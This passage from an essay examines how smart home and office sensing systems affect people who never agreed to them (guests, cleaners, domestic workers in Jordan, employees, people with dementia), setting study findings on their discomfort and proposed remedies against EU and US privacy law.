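People who felt uncomfortable did not always act on it, especially away from home. When Cobb and colleagues asked what people had done to feel more comfortable, 33 described unplugging, muting or covering a device in their own home, but only six had done so at the home of a friend or relative. Only six had talked to the owner about it, although focus group members often suggested this. Another 30 had changed their own behaviour, for example by moving a conversation or cutting a visit short. A learning system would misinterpret such changes. For example, if people avoid the living room because of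 a microphone, the heating system may infer that nobody wants it warm.

The survey also asked whether people would turn off or move a device that made somebody else uncomfortable:

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Someone working at their home | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 16% | 55% |

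These answers are about an imagined request. Real owners might be more willing to agree when the person is in front of them, or less willing when the device is useful. Still, the answers differed greatly depending on whether a friend or a worker was asking. A cleaner with ten clients could expect about four to agree outright. People who answered "it depends" most often wanted to judge the reason for the discomfort first, so the incidental user would have to explain why the sensor bothered them. One focus group member worried that just raising a privacy concern makes a person look suspicious.

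### Housemates and family rules

People who live with a device come to feel that it is partly theirs, even when they lack an owner's controls. For *Owning and Sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 19 people about smart speakers, ten who lived with one and nine who had come across one as visitors. Residents who used the speaker regularly tended to call themselves owners even though someone else held the account. Familiarity did not improve their understanding of how it worked, and their worries about data were similar to the visitors'. Both groups followed an unwritten etiquette about using someone else's speaker but were unsure what it allowed.

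The participants were mostly students and young professionals in Edinburgh, aged 20 to 34. Flatmates of that age are perhaps more used to negotiating over shared things than live-in carers or grandparents are.

Families may never discuss consent as such. In *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy*, Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues (2023) followed six families in a small British city for at least six months each as they chose, installed and used ordinary smart home products. Privacy usually came up as part of everyday concerns rather than as a topic in its own right. The families managed it through roles and rules that shifted with the situation, but the products were designed for fixed permissions. Kraemer and colleagues recommend that devices make activities covered by a household rule more visible to everyone instead of enforcing the rule.

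That is good advice for the families the researchers studied, whom they chose partly to learn how healthy relationships cope. A household rule such as "nobody looks at the bedroom sensor's history" works because the people bound by it see each other every day. A cleaner doesn't help make such rules and may not know they exist.

### Workers who cannot easily say no

Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026), in *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, studied Jordan, where refusal is especially difficult for domestic workers. Most are migrant women, and under the sponsorship system they cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. Albayaydh and colleagues reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and held 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. The participants included households, domestic workers, policymakers, labour law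 experts and activists.

Between the two rounds, Jordan had passed a data protection law. It raised awareness of privacy but did not clearly define how its protections applied inside private homes. Some households that had previously justified their monitoring as security used this uncertainty to present it as lawful. Albayaydh and colleagues call this the "compliance paradox". Domestic workers adapted to more intensive monitoring with whatever small forms of resistance they could manage.

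The interviews show that a privacy law can have this effect, but not how often it does, or how much of the change came from the law rather than from new devices that households had bought in the meantime. The study also covers smart home monitoring in general, including cameras, which reveal more than a thermostat does. But a thermostat's record of when a worker was there would be enough to start an argument about wages, and a worker who depends on her employer for the right to stay in the country can't risk that argument.

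Office workers are usually much freer, but they too may hesitate to refuse an employer's request. The lighting controllers in the earlier office tests relied on presence data. An employee might be happy for the lights to come on when she arrives but not want her manager to learn that she arrived at 9:40.

### When capacity comes and goes

Some people can give informed consent only some of the time, or not at all. Researchers face this problem when they test monitoring technology with people who have dementia. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a 2025 review, found that several studies treated participants' capacity to consent as a difficulty. It suggests checking regularly whether the person still understands and still wants to take part, because an agreement may mean little months later. Some researchers turned to a carer or another proxy, which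 leaves open what to do when the carer wants the person to continue and the person doesn't.

The review quotes one study's observation that people who forget why they agreed to monitoring can become anxious about being watched, and disable or destroy the equipment. The software treats a smashed sensor as an equipment fault, but smashing it may well be the clearest refusal the person can give.

*A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the protocol for a pilot in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, holds that a diagnosis does not by itself remove someone's capacity to decide. The researchers planned to adapt information to each person's abilities, monitor consent throughout and put the person's own wishes above the family's. Participants could leave at any time. Because it is a protocol, it can't show how well this worked when participants and their families disagreed.

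Both sources concern research, where somebody has the job of checking on consent. In ordinary care, there may be no such person once the sensors are installed. People can also easily refuse a wristband by taking it off, but they don't have that option with a motion sensor high on a bedroom wall.

Someone who can no longer follow an explanation of data storage may need a representative to decide about sensors and inferences. But they can often still say when the room is too cold, and their legal capacity has no bearing on whether they are right. The heating should therefore keep a simple dial that the resident can use, even if a relative has agreed to everything else on their behalf.

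### Five remedies tested on three people

Designers have proposed several ways to protect people who never accepted the system's terms. How well each protection works depends on what the person could lose by using it.

| Remedy | Guest | Cleaner | Office employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Helps if the guest sees it on arrival | Informs her, but declining may cost her the job | Informs them, but they still have to work there |
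| Physical off switch | Works if the host doesn't mind | The household may notice the gap in the record | May also switch off a service that colleagues want |
| Guest mode | Good fit, if the host turns it on | Could run on every visit, if the household agrees | Poor fit for someone who is there every day |
| Processing kept on site | Keeps readings from the manufacturer | The household can still see them | The employer can still see them |
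| Optimistic access control | Alerts don't reach a guest without the app | She may get the alert and be afraid to complain | Works only if complaints have consequences |

People ask most for *notices*. In Cobb and colleagues' survey, 70% said it was very important to know that a device was present, and 73% wanted to know what data it would actually collect. P2P Foundation's *Ethical Guidelines for Ubiquitous Computing* proposes that systems be "self-disclosing", so that anyone who encounters one can find out who owns it and what it can do. A sign by the front door could cover all three kinds of agreement in a sentence: "The thermostat detects movement, learns when rooms are in use and turns down the heating when it senses nobody." But a sign does not give people a way to avoid the data collection, which 73% also wanted.

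An off switch lets people refuse to be sensed. One focus group member drew a red switch at the front door that would turn off every connected device in the house. If a guest instead covers the motion sensor, a thermostat that treats a lack of motion as a sign that the house is empty may let it go cold. A better switch would stop the sensing and hold the current temperature.

A system in *guest mode* would keep the house comfortable without learning anything during the visit. Turning off Auto-Schedule on an older Nest has much the same effect. A system could also switch modes by itself when it detects an unfamiliar person, but it would have to sense and classify guests before it could protect them from being sensed.

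*Processing data on site* protects people from companies. Meng and colleagues explain that when someone asks Alexa to turn on a living room light, the request goes to Amazon and then to the bulb's maker before the light comes on. Handling the request inside the house would cut out both companies. This would satisfy a guest who distrusts Amazon, but it wouldn't help a cleaner who is worried about her employer, because the employer owns the box that stores the readings.

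Under *optimistic access control*, a system allows an action without prior approval but notifies the people affected, so they can object afterwards. Malkin and colleagues tested people's reactions to two versions. In the first, anyone in the home can start using a device by scanning a code on or near it, and existing users receive a notification and can revoke access. In the second, people who have been approved once can look through a device's stored data whenever they like, but the system notifies anyone whose data they open.

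About 20% of respondents preferred these versions to the more familiar choices. For looking at data from cameras, smart locks and security systems, the optimistic version was the most popular choice. In the survey that asked about controlling a thermostat, 20 out of 100 people chose it. Respondents were imagining how they would feel, so the surveys don't show whether people would read the alerts. Past behaviour is not very encouraging, since 22 of 53 smart speaker owners had never looked at the speaker's history and another seven did not know how.

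The method depends on people who will see one another again and want to stay on good terms. Malkin and colleagues say it suits one-time visitors and abusive relationships poorly, and that domestic workers may need something else. A system could still apply the idea to its own actions. When it lowered the heating, a display in the room could show the change and an option to reverse it, so that a guest without an app would see it too.

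### European law on the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. The others include carrying out a contract, meeting a legal duty and pursuing a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't outweigh. An employer could therefore run occupancy sensors to save energy without consent, as long as the sensing was necessary and proportionate and the staff knew about it.

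Where consent is the basis, Article 4 requires it to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The "specific" requirement supports the cleaner's distinction between warming the house and timing her work. Employers may struggle to show that consent was "freely given", because the preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The law also requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, so a thermostat's maker can't treat an untouched dial as consent, although the thermostat may treat it as a sign of comfort. Manganello, in a thesis on consent, notes that earlier approaches accepted passivity as agreement and ended up legitimising uses of data that people later recognised as wrong.

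Private homes are largely outside these rules. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". It does apply to companies that supply the means of processing the data, but both the individual and the company can still avoid responsibility. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, examined the privacy policies of 20 makers of video doorbells and smart cameras. Where the policies mentioned people other than the user, they offered only disclaimers that left responsibility with the owner. The European terms of Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, treat the owner as the "controller", the party that decides how and why to use the data, and Ring as only a processor. If a guest complains to the company, it may reply that the owner is responsible, and the owner may then rely on the household exemption.

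The exemption has limits. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a British court found for a woman whose neighbour's Ring devices had captured images and sound from her property. The devices could pick up sound from as far as 20 metres away. An indoor thermostat would rarely sense the neighbours. The exemption may not cover a household that uses its sensors to check on a paid cleaner, since employing somebody is not obviously a purely personal activity.

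The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products the right to obtain the data those products generate and pass it to another company. Since 12 September 2026, new products have also had to be designed to make this data easily accessible. A "user" is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it or receives a related service. A tenant who rents a flat with its thermostat could qualify, but a guest or cleaner normally would not. If the owner requests personal data about somebody else, the manufacturer needs a legal basis under the GDPR to hand it over. The Act's preamble also excludes information that a company infers from the data with complex proprietary algorithms. An owner may therefore be entitled to a thermostat's movement readings but not to the preferences its maker inferred from them.

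Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, even if workers consent, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces or voices. The ban would cover an office system that dimmed the lights when a camera detected stress in someone's face. It would not cover a system that learned from a dial that the same person likes 21 °C. It probably would not cover one that judged from skin temperature that she was cold either, because the Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions.

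Giannopoulou (2020) argues more generally in *Algorithmic systems* that established privacy rules have been difficult to apply to systems built on large-scale data processing. The emotion ban avoids part of that problem because it doesn't depend on consent.

### The American approach

In the United States, data protection depends largely on the state. The prevailing method is notice and choice, in which a company publishes its privacy terms and treats people who keep using the service as having agreed. This suits incidental users such as babysitters even less than the European rules do, because they have no account to close and have probably never seen the notice.

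Regulators can still act when a company misuses recordings. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Ring after finding that employees and contractors could watch customers' videos without consent. Liu and colleagues point out that the people recorded also included neighbours, visitors and delivery workers, and that remedies in such cases almost always go to the device's users, not to the others recorded.

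### The room itself

All these privacy rules apply only when personal data is used. If a thermostat uses a guest's movements to decide that the living room can be cooler, the GDPR may cover the movements and the inference, but it gives the guest no general right to a say in the temperature. A timer that cools the room by the same amount makes the guest just as cold, but the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it uses no personal data.

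Article 22 is the part of the GDPR that comes closest to regulating the changes an ambient system makes to a room. It restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dimming an office or cooling a living room would rarely qualify, but turning off the heating in a frail person's bedroom might.

Other laws regulate the conditions in a room without requiring the occupants' consent. An EU directive on workplaces requires the temperature to be adequate for the people working there, however the controller chose the setting. The employer need not consult each of them before moving from 22 °C to 20 °C. The directive builds on the EU's framework law on health and safety at work, which excludes domestic servants. These rules therefore give a cleaner whom a household employs directly no right to a warm house while she works, though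 she may have some rights over the data recorded about her there.
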